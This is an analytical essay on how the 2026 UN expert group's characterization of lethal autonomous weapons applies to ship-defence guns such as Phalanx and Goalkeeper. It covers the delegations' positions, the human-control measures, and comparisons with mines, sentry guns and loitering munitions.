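The last clarification left room for an exemption without naming any weapon that might get one. Italy still preferred that arrangement in August 2026 and wanted later negotiations to decide whether to exclude particular weapons.

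### Who wanted defensive systems left out

The group returned to the question on 31 August 2026, at the start of the last week of its mandate. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that morning's meeting, Norway's delegate said that some delegations wanted the characterization to leave out existing systems that had caused little controversy, such as close-in weapon systems. Norway saw no problem in including them, because they "simply do not raise particular concerns" about human judgement and control. It added that a characterization creates no obligations, and that states could narrow a broad one later more easily than they could widen a narrow one.

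Norway gave no reason for its confidence in the guns. Its approach would at least test that confidence, because navies would have to check the guns against the control measures, whereas no one would have to check them if they were excluded.

Czechia made the fullest case for caution. In the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, its delegate warned against wording that would automatically cover defensive systems working under strict time limits against "incoming material threats". The delegate's examples were air and missile defences and the active protection systems that shoot down weapons fired at vehicles. This is an argument from principle, because time pressure and a target with nobody inside would be equally good reasons to exempt a new weapon. But Czechia also asked the group to distinguish between setting criteria for targets and choosing a specific target. By that distinction,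 a gun in automatic mode falls within the characterization, because its crew has only set the criteria.

China's delegate argued that the "emerging technologies" in the group's mandate should not include weapons that had existed for a long time or that international law already regulated. This is a reasonable reading of "emerging", but a weapon's age is a poor reason to think that people control it, and the argument would apply even better to mines than to close-in guns.

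Several countries that own the guns did not seem worried about a broad characterization. On 31 August Brazil spoke for 39 member states that considered the latest draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. They included Belgium, Chile, Peru and Portugal, which all currently use Goalkeeper. These governments may have expected the guns to be allowed under whatever rules followed, or may have thought that any treaty was many years away.

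### Designed to kill or able to kill

Three delegations wanted the characterization to depend on what a weapon's designers had intended. China proposed counting a system only if it was "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of an autonomous device built mainly to mark or light up battlefield targets. Such a device might kill somebody in extreme circumstances, but China thought including it would distract from weapons meant to kill.

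Israel and India wanted to replace "can" with "designed to" in the phrase "can identify, select and engage". Israel argued that a weapon's design shows its intended use, which is crucial when states define and review weapons, and that other CCW protocols already use such wording. India said the change was not a red line. It also distinguished its proposal from the phrase "primarily designed to", which appears in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons and had led to disputes.

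China's proposal would have exempted both Phalanx and Goalkeeper, because engineers designed them primarily to destroy missiles. The words "designed to" alone would have exempted neither gun, because the designers meant both to find and engage targets without help. But Israel and India also wanted to add "with lethal force", and a navy might have argued that a gun designed to hit missiles was not designed to use lethal force.

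Switzerland objected that a design test would shift attention from what a system can do to what its makers say it is for. Norway added that intentions are hard to prove. Its delegate said most weapons are designed to have a physical effect that people can use for different purposes, so a test based on intent to kill would cover only anti-personnel weapons. In den Bosch cited the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers discovered was extremely effective against tanks. Using Phalanx against small boats is a similar change of role.

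On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch read out how he understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the characterization depends on what a system can do, not on its design purpose or primary function, and that the group "considered and did not adopt" proposals framed in those terms. When he asked for comments, nobody disputed this. A navy therefore can't easily argue that Phalanx falls outside the characterization because its main purpose is missile defence, since it can also hit an aircraft.

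### What the adopted text covers

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch had stopped the clock that day so that delegates could keep working, which probably explains why AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday, 5 September.

The characterization is in paragraph 25. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes and analyses its opening sentence in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the blog of the European Journal of International Law. A lethal autonomous weapon system has to meet four conditions:

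- It combines one or more weapons with other technology, all "operating together".
- It is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target".
- It can do this "in a way that results in loss of life".
- It needs no "intervention by a human being operating the system".

The loss-of-life condition is a compromise. The United States, Russia and others had insisted that the main sentence mention lethality, while Panama asked whether a weapon would escape the rules if it took off a civilian's leg without killing anyone. According to the report, a system must be able to kill to fall under the rules, but a particular use of it doesn't have to kill anyone.

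Phalanx and Goalkeeper meet this condition because they can shoot down aircraft with people inside. This is awkward for anyone who defends them as anti-materiel weapons. If they could harm only objects, their owners would have a good argument that the characterization did not apply to the guns.

In automatic mode the guns also need no intervention, so a supervisor's veto doesn't take them out of the characterization, however well it works.

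It is less clear that Phalanx "identifies" anything, since it tests only how an object moves. Under the November 2024 wording, selecting a target was enough. The adopted wording also requires identification, so a navy could argue that it doesn't cover a gun that cannot tell a helicopter from a missile. In a separate article on target selection, Sari (2026) describes a long dispute in the GGE over how broadly to read "identification" and "selection".

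South Africa had unintentionally given that argument some support when it proposed covering only systems that can "positively" identify a target. Norway replied that if a weapon cannot identify targets that well, that is more reason for concern. This is persuasive, because the narrow reading would exempt weapons for being crude. In den Bosch's explanation also fits the broader reading, in which a system identifies a target by picking out an object that matches a preset category.

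### The disagreement over "operating together"

Earlier drafts described the parts of an autonomous weapon as "functionally integrated". Sari read this as covering only technology that the weapon needed in order to work. For example, a military weather station might send data to a missile battery, but the battery could fire without it, so the station would not be part of the weapon system.

In den Bosch replaced the phrase with "operating together" because delegations understood the old one differently, and he thought the meaning stayed the same. Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors, computers and weapons, one sensor might find a target today and a different one tomorrow, so nobody could say in advance which parts make up the system. The word "capable" adds to the problem, since a sensor might count as part of the system merely because it could contribute to an attack. Article 36 of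 Additional Protocol I might then require states to carry out legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon.

The loose wording matters little for a Phalanx working alone, because its radar, computer and gun are on one mount. But if the gun takes data from Aegis, the ship's own radars and combat system may also be part of the autonomous weapon. The loose wording also has an advantage. If the combat system of the USS Thomas Hudner fired the 5-inch gun without a sailor's approval, paragraph 25 would cover the combination, whereas a rule written only for close-in guns would not.

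### Has the crew chosen a "specific group of targets"?

Paragraph 25 excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Setting general characteristics for targets is not enough. Brazil understood the exclusion as a way to leave out fire-and-forget weapons, which guide themselves to a chosen target after launch.

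The dispute was about how loosely a person could describe a group. The ICRC warned that someone might read the phrase as covering a whole class, such as tanks in general. Pakistan pointed out that armed forces usually define groups of targets by their characteristics, so the exclusion might undo the rule that setting characteristics is not enough. The ICRC, Austria and several others preferred "group of specific targets". Türkiye wanted to keep the exclusion in full.

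In den Bosch kept the phrase and recorded that it meant the personnel must have determined the group themselves. His example was "a particular formation" that they had identified. The exclusion does not apply if people set only a category and the system decides which objects within it to engage.

Suppose a destroyer's radar operators are tracking four incoming missiles and the captain switches Phalanx to automatic. The exclusion does not seem to apply, because the captain has identified a particular formation but has not determined what the gun will engage. In automatic mode, it may also fire at other objects that pass its tests, such as a returning helicopter. A gun that fired only at tracks a sailor had marked would probably qualify for the exclusion, even if its computer chose the order and moment of firing.

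Manual mode is harder to classify. The opening sentence of the characterization still covers Phalanx in that mode, because the gun is *capable* of firing by itself once a sailor changes a setting. The exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack. A sailor who approves firing at one missile has arguably determined a specific target, but someone could object that the computer picked the missile and the sailor only agreed. If the exclusion does apply, the same gun can fit the characterization at some points in a watch and not at others.

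Brazil proposed that the personnel must also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". It was thinking mainly of loitering munitions, armed drones that can circle for hours or days while they search for a target. The situation may have changed completely by the time such a drone attacks. Ireland agreed that an operator's assessment gets worse the longer a system operates.

In den Bosch tried a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement". Pakistan called it the most important improvement in the text, but Singapore replied that nobody can say in advance exactly when even an ordinary missile or torpedo will hit a moving target. Britain preferred "circumstances", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". The understandings that In den Bosch read out on 4 September cover the choice of targets but not the timing. None of these wordings would have changed the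 result for a gun in automatic mode, because its crew decides neither the specific target nor the moment of firing.

### The control measures applied to the guns

Because the characterization covers the guns, their acceptability depends on the rules for human control. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and did not use the word "meaningful". This wording suits the guns because it allows looser supervision on an empty ocean than beside an airport, but it also lets each navy judge its own context.

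The draft listed five measures that states should take. The group later reworded them, so the table uses the December versions, with the same marks as the earlier scorecard.

| Measure in the December draft | Phalanx and Goalkeeper in automatic mode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations | Warships have one, but the person must make the assessment before switching the mode on | Met only by procedure |
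| Effects that users can anticipate and control, through limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | The magazine limits the number of engagements, and the crew must limit the time and area | Met only by procedure, apart from the number of engagements |
| No significant change to the mission parameters without human intervention | Phalanx follows fixed rules, and nothing published suggests that Goalkeeper rewrites its own | Met by design for Phalanx, and probably for Goalkeeper |
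| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself | A sailor can stop the gun, but perhaps not before the first burst ends | Met only by procedure |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | The crew must choose a clear area, because neither gun can recognise a civilian aircraft | Met only by procedure |

The guns do not clearly fail any of the five requirements. They most easily meet the one that mainly concerns weapons that learn during a mission, but learning is not what worries people about Phalanx.

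Whether the guns pass the test for deactivation depends on what "timely" means. A sailor who notices a mistake can usually stop the gun before it turns to another target. If "timely" means soon enough to save the first target, the guns often fail, because the first burst is so short.

The December draft's limit on targets is looser than the ICRC's proposed restriction to military objectives by nature. If a fishing boat full of explosives counts as a "military object", Phalanx could fire at it under the December wording but not under the ICRC's rule. The draft would therefore have restricted the guns less in their weakest role.

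On 3 September, In den Bosch introduced the last major revision. According to the United Nations transcript, he described many of his changes to the control measures as stylistic. He split one measure in two and replaced words such as "substantially", which he found ambiguous, with "material" throughout. According to his later summary, the group's final report still required control and human judgement, and also required that people be able to understand a system's use and likely effects.

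### Türkiye's statement on self-protection

Just before the adoption, Türkiye put on record its view that one of the measures, paragraph 36D, does not rule out autonomous functions that stay within mission parameters a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". It also said that references to control should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

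This describes a ship-defence gun well, because the captain authorises the parameters by switching to automatic mode and the gun then protects the ship. But Türkiye may have been thinking more of other weapons. Earlier in the week its delegate had spoken of systems that must be able to defend themselves when an enemy jams their communications.

The statement is one state's interpretation, not an agreed exemption for defensive systems. Nobody answered it before In den Bosch suspended the meeting, but silence at the end of a long week is weak evidence of agreement. "Self-protection" is also too broad to work as an exemption alone, since it could cover both a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that fires at anyone who comes near it.

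### What the group deleted

The clearest loss since December was a paragraph saying that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. It would have let states keep only the minimum needed for training and for developing countermeasures.

In den Bosch removed it on 3 September. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the report to address the risk that such weapons might end up in the wrong hands. The paragraph on legal reviews moved up by one number, which suggests that the group also dropped or merged another paragraph near the control measures on the final day.

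A week later, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, Austria complained about the deletion of "important paragraphs". Its delegate said a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Austria still considered the result a solid basis for a treaty.

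The dropped paragraph on manufacture would have made little difference to Phalanx and Goalkeeper. Navies can use both guns lawfully in at least some settings, so the ban on transfers would not have stopped their sale. The exclusion for chosen targets, which was not in the December draft either, matters more for these guns. Norway called the June 2026 version that introduced it "a marked step back". The exclusion gives a navy a reason to argue about whether individual engagements are covered, even though the guns generally are.

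### The Review Conference of November 2026

In its report to the Review Conference, the GGE recommended that member states endorse the set of elements, without prejudging what kind of instrument might follow, and decide by consensus how the work would continue.

Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and warned that another round of discussion would not settle the questions the experts had left open. Russia saw no convincing argument for new bans or restrictions. It thought each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control, and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion. Britain and China wanted a new mandate that all members could accept, but neither insisted that it lead to a binding treaty.

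The conference met from 16 to 20 November. The member states extended the work to 2028 without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and left open whether any eventual instrument would have legal force. For now, no navy has a new legal duty to change how it uses Phalanx or Goalkeeper. States that own the guns also have two more years to seek an exemption, because paragraph 25 still allows states to change the characterization.

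## Testing each reason on other cases

States that want an exemption for ship-defence guns will need to explain how these guns differ from other weapons that choose their own targets. If the four grounds are principles, applying them to those other weapons should also lead to sensible judgements. If people use a ground to defend Phalanx but ignore it elsewhere, that ground is probably not why they accept Phalanx.

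### Four weapons that share some of the grounds

SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) lists active protection systems, robotic sentries and loitering weapons as classes separate from air defence. Naval mines are much older than any of them.

An active protection system, such as Israel's Trophy, shields an armoured vehicle by shooting down incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles. A rocket flying at 300 metres a second from a launcher 100 metres away arrives in a third of a second, so nobody in the vehicle has time to veto the system's shot.

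A naval mine may sit in the water for months, with nobody watching it, before a ship comes near. The simplest kind explodes on contact. The legal scholar Crootof (2015) writes in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that Russia and China also use the PMK-2, which releases a torpedo when a ship passes.

A border sentry gun stands at a fixed post and fires at people. South Korea's Super aEgis II can find a human-sized target up to 2.2 kilometres away in the dark. It is designed to request input from a human supervisor, but it also has a mode that works without one.

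The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles in search of enemy radars, and its operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites a search time of 2.5 hours and a range of more than 300 miles.

The verdicts on active protection and sentry guns in this table come from Amoroso and Tamburrini's *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a later version of their proposal for different levels of control.

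| Weapon | Aimed at objects | Short activation | Supervised | Limited surroundings | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against missiles | Yes | If the crew keeps it short | Yes, for a few seconds | Usually | Acceptable |
| Active protection system | Yes | Not if the vehicle is in danger for long | In name only | Often not | Acceptable, except among many civilians |
| Naval mine | Yes, though ships have crews | No | No | Depends on where the navy lays it | Lawful under special rules |
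| Border sentry gun | No | No | Yes, often for minutes | Yes, a closed zone | Acceptable only if a person approves each shot |
| Harpy | Yes | No | Nobody confirms the target | No | Disputed |

### Which grounds carry weight

Supervision explains these judgements poorly. A person walking towards a sentry gun takes about 26 minutes to cover 2.2 kilometres, so the gun's supervisor has far more time to intervene than a Phalanx operator. Yet people object much more to the sentry gun than to Phalanx, and they accept active protection systems, whose supervisors have no time to intervene.

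Amoroso and Tamburrini place Trophy at the level of control where a person can override it. This can only mean that the crew can switch it off between attacks. For the sentry gun, where the decision needs more judgement and there is time for it, they require a person to approve each shot. This is reasonable, but it means that supervision matters most for the targets that people least often mention when they defend Phalanx.

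The sentry gun is also the best test of the argument that ship guns are acceptable because they target objects, since it has a supervisor and a closed zone but aims at people. The ICRC's reason for treating people differently does not depend on ship guns. Surrender can be hard to recognise, because there is no single agreed way to do it and some states read a white flag only as a wish to talk. A sensor may also fail to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to raise it. A missile cannot surrender, so a gun that fires only at missiles avoids the problem.

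However, Harpy shows that aiming at objects is not enough to make a weapon acceptable. Harpy attacks hostile radars, which are military objectives by nature, and it identifies its targets better than Phalanx does. It compares radar emissions with a stored library of enemy systems and aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting, while Phalanx checks only how an object moves.

The doubts about Harpy mostly concern where it will strike. The operator launches it without knowing whether the enemy radar it hits will be in a desert or beside a block of flats. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that civilians may enter the search area during the flight. A ship's crew knows the gun will fire within a few kilometres of the ship, even though it doesn't know when a missile will come. The surroundings therefore matter for the same reason with all these weapons, which is also why Amoroso and Tamburrini would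 keep Trophy's automatic mode away from crowds.

Short activation seems to matter mainly because surroundings change. A 1907 treaty on naval mines supports this reading. It requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine has no such time limit, but must become harmless if it breaks loose. The drafters were worried about mines drifting to places nobody had chosen. A ship that leaves its gun in automatic mode for a day has a similar problem, because the ship and the traffic around it both move.

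The comparison also reveals a fifth reason, which is that Phalanx and Trophy fire at something that already seems to be on its way to kill people. Its approach is evidence that it is hostile, and waiting for more evidence could be fatal. Harpy, by contrast, searches for a radar that may not be threatening anyone at that moment. Amoroso and Tamburrini also rely on this reason, since they accept a mere veto only for anti-materiel weapons with "exclusively defensive functions". It cannot be sufficient, because a border sentry gun is also defensive.

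Five weapons are too few to isolate the effect of each reason, because they differ in several ways at once. But the verdicts change with target type and surroundings in ways that make sense. How much duration matters seems to depend on the surroundings, and giving a person a few seconds to veto an attack makes little visible difference to the verdict.

### Where familiarity explains the verdict

The usual verdict on naval mines is the hardest to defend on the four grounds. Nobody supervises a mine, it can stay active for months, and a simple contact mine cannot distinguish a warship from a merchant ship. A navy can reduce the risk to civilian ships in the surrounding waters by warning them to stay away, but that would probably not be enough to justify the weapon if it were first proposed today.

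The usual reasons for leaving mines out of the debate are fairly weak. According to Sari, the GGE has treated mines as adequately governed by Amended Protocol II of the CCW. But that protocol covers mines on land and expressly excludes anti-ship mines at sea. Sari also distinguishes mines from autonomous weapons because a mine reacts passively and does not choose between targets. That is a sensible definition of selection, but a mine's passivity doesn't give anyone more control over what it sinks. Long use and a 1907 treaty explain the lenient treatment better than any of the four grounds.

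Familiarity is also part of the argument for defensive guns. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a strict standard for all weapons partly because some systems "have long been considered acceptable". They also give reasons taken from the 2014 statement in which ICRAC, which favours strict limits, set out its own demanding test. ICRAC described weapons that sense and react to military objects as performing a few defined actions in predictable surroundings, with little risk to civilians and "constant vigilant human evaluation".

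Most of that describes Phalanx on the open sea. However, the crew must supply the constant vigilance, and the Stark's technician was absent. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) similarly describes older sensor-triggered weapons as largely defensive and often fixed in place. A Phalanx mount is fixed to its ship, but the ship can leave the open sea and enter a harbour.

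There are therefore reasons besides familiarity to accept the use of Phalanx in automatic mode against missiles. Familiarity better explains why this approval extends to use against crewed aircraft and small boats, and why there is no fixed limit on how long a crew may leave the mode on.

### Who verifies the target?

The law requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four parts:

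- *Gathering information* about the possible target.
- *Assessing its reliability*, since a sensor reading or a report may be wrong.
- *Legal characterisation*, which means deciding whether this kind of thing is a lawful target.
- *Individuation*, which means confirming that the particular object about to be hit is the thing that somebody judged lawful.

Individuation, or identifying a particular object as the target, is the difficult part for an autonomous weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's shorter version of the argument, gives the example of a mobile rocket launcher. A commander may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. If the weapon finds its target after activation, the commander has no particular object to verify beforehand.

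Sari concludes that people cannot complete the duty when they switch the weapon on. This contradicts the ICRC, which wants people to make every legal judgement by then. He has three objections to its position:

- The technical and legal parts of verification are hard to separate. A machine that matches a signature to a required level of confidence is already doing some of what the law asks for.
- The duty concerns the specific object under attack, and at activation nobody has picked one out.
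- The ICRC itself says that people must keep collecting information up to and during an attack. If the attack begins at activation, something has to collect and assess information after that point, and in an autonomous weapon this is the machine.

Sari argues that no autonomous weapon could be lawful if people had to make every such judgement before activating it. The ICRC does not accept that conclusion, because it wants to restrict most of these weapons and ban only some.

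Sari's examples are Harpy and the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that can recognise types of target, but his four parts also fit Phalanx. Lawyers and commanders settle the legal characterisation in advance, because an anti-ship missile is a military objective by nature. The radar gathers information, and the crew may add more from the ship's other sensors. The gun then applies its three tests of motion, and in automatic mode nobody has to confirm the result.

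Those tests are weak as individuation, because a friendly aircraft can pass them too. Suppose that, over some period, *m* missiles and *f* friendly or civilian aircraft pass the tests. The chance that any one of these objects is a missile is:

*m / (m + f)*

The gun cannot increase the share of missiles among the objects that pass its tests, because the tests do not separate missiles from aircraft that also pass. If four missiles approach and no aircraft is near, the share is 100%. If a returning helicopter also passes the tests, the share falls to 80%. If one missile and nine aircraft pass the tests during a long patrol near an airfield, it is 10%.

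Sari reports that countries set different standards of certainty. Norway requires that a target be more likely than not lawful, while France requires "reasonable certainty". The helicopter example passes the Norwegian standard but might fail the French one, and the airfield example fails both. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the required certainty depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Firing at a missile seconds from a crowded ship would require less certainty than attacking a distant radar.

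So the gun performs the last check, but the crew makes that check useful by keeping *f* close to zero. On an empty sea during an attack, Sari and the ICRC would reach much the same practical result, because the crew can judge nearly everything that might trigger the gun and individuation therefore makes little difference.

They differ more when the surroundings are uncertain. Sari thinks the law allows a machine to do all four parts of verification if it can do them well enough and if the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. But where people could feasibly verify the target with more confidence, other things being equal, they have to take part. This is a good legal defence of automatic firing at a fast missile, but a poor one for a small boat, which an operator has time to look at.

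He also suggests programming a weapon to hold fire when its software cannot resolve doubts about a target. Goalkeeper's IFF check is a simple version of this, but a Phalanx crew has to do the check itself.

### The same gun as a newcomer

A new gun identical to Phalanx but never used at sea could still skip the American directive's senior review for autonomous weapons, because the exemption does not depend on a weapon's age or service record. This counts against the idea that the exemption merely protects old weapons, although its drafters may have had old weapons in mind.

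The gun would still need testing and a legal review. According to the ICRC, the reviewer must be satisfied that a weapon is lawful in its normal or expected use and must be able to understand and predict how it works. The three tests of motion would help, because the reviewer could work out from them most of what would trigger the gun. If the designers limited it to firing at missiles on the open sea, it would probably pass once trials showed that it worked.

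But a careful reviewer would ask why the gun lacks Goalkeeper's IFF check, the army's self-destructing rounds, a timer on automatic mode and a recorder that logs each use of that mode. There may be good reasons. Self-destructing rounds might be worse at stopping a missile, for example, and an IFF check might take time. The designers of a new gun would have to explain these choices, which the makers of an accepted gun can treat as settled.

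Automatic fire at small boats would probably be judged unacceptable, because the gun cannot tell an attacker from a fishing boat. The new gun would therefore get narrower approval than Phalanx, which has a good reputation in general.

### Adding a learned classifier

Suppose the new gun chooses targets with a learned classifier, a program trained on thousands of recorded radar tracks to recognise missiles. The classifier might do better than the three tests, because a missile and a helicopter probably differ in how they accelerate and reflect radar, and it could detect those differences.

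It is hard to know when a learned classifier will be wrong. Sari writes that the SPICE-250 recognises targets by "learned proxy features", which stand in for the features that matter in law. Speed and heading are proxies too, since no law makes an object a target for flying fast towards a ship, but people chose those proxies and can list the cases they get wrong. A crew that knows Phalanx may mistake a helicopter for a missile can plan around that mistake, which it could not do if a classifier sometimes made the same mistake for reasons nobody had found.

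Testing can partly make up for this. To be 95% confident that the classifier mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in a thousand for a missile, testers would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. The encounters would also have to resemble those in war, when an enemy may be trying to deceive the system. The ICRC says states must review a weapon again if new software changes how it selects or engages targets, so testers might have to repeat some of this work after the classifier is retrained.

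The ICRC worries most about systems that keep learning after activation, which it thinks would probably be indiscriminate by nature. A classifier that stopped learning before the voyage would avoid that problem, but it could still fail the ICRC's standard if its users could not understand or predict what it would do.

A classifier would be safer if the designers kept the three tests and let it only hold fire. The gun would then engage an object only if it passed the tests and the classifier also identified it as a target. The classifier could never add a helicopter or an airliner to the gun's targets. Its mistakes would instead let missiles through and endanger the ship's own crew. A navy might find that unacceptable, but this design would be much easier to justify legally than a classifier that could start an engagement by itself.

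The classifier also makes an old gun's record less useful as evidence. Decades of experience with fixed rules would be very little help in predicting how a new gun would behave if it had the same barrel but chose its targets differently.

### What long use can prove

There is a serious case for relying on experience. Phalanx has gone through sea trials, wars and several redesigns, and its known problems involve helicopters, towing aircraft and, reportedly, chaff. Nobody could list the problems of a new gun with the same confidence. Long use has also given navies time to write procedures and military lawyers time to examine them.

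State practice also has legal weight. A practice becomes customary international law when states generally follow it and accept it as law. How the parties to a treaty later apply it can also guide its interpretation, if their practice shows that they agree on what it means. More than twenty navies have bought Phalanx, and other states have not treated automatic missile defence as unlawful, which is some evidence that the law permits it.

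Crootof made the best-known version of this argument in 2015. She defined an autonomous weapon as one that can independently select and engage targets, using information it has gathered and limits that people have programmed. She said such weapons were already in service, including Phalanx, Goalkeeper and Harpy, although most people on both sides of the debate then thought that none existed yet. She argued that the whole class could not be inherently unlawful, since states used these weapons lawfully and "with little to no critique".

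This argument is a strong answer to the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law. One lawful example refutes that claim, and Phalanx firing at a missile far from anyone else is a good one. But the argument proves only that some uses are lawful, not that running a gun in automatic mode beside a busy port is. Crootof herself wanted new international rules.

Her definition also weakens the evidence from use, because it classifies weapons by what they can do. A gun counts as autonomous even if its crew never turns on automatic mode. She compares such a gun to a robot vacuum cleaner that can roam a whole room but whose owner only ever sets it to clean one spot. In a footnote, she describes close-in guns as operating only in semi-autonomous modes, which is hard to reconcile with the reports of Phalanx in automatic mode during the Gulf War. If the footnote were right, the guns'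 record would show that states accept human approval of each shot, not automatic firing.

These guns may also have escaped criticism because nearly everyone thought autonomous weapons belonged to the future. If so, people can hardly have considered those already at sea and approved of them. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called automatic defences "precursors" to the weapons it wanted to ban. Crootof was right that the report and its opponents had overlooked how autonomous these systems already were, but this makes their silence weaker evidence of consent.

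She separately predicts that states will not give up useful weapons they already own. She lists eight qualities that help a weapons ban succeed and finds that only one, an active civil society campaign, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. That may be a good forecast of what states will agree to, but it does not address whether a sailor has enough control over a gun.

Secrecy also limits the argument from long use. Lawyers generally treat silence as acceptance only if the silent states could have reacted and had reason to. Foreign governments could see that a ship carried Phalanx, but not how long its crew left it in automatic mode, how often it picked out the wrong object or how often a sailor stopped it in time. Their silence may show that they accepted the gun, but it is much weaker evidence that they accepted how crews used it.

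The trials have a similar gap. They are good evidence that Phalanx can hit missiles, but human control depends more on how reliably the gun avoids firing at anything else, which the best-known trials mostly did not measure. Navies may have good data on this from exercises and operations, in which case their confidence in the gun may be well founded. But outsiders who cite its long service are mostly relying on not having heard of many accidents.
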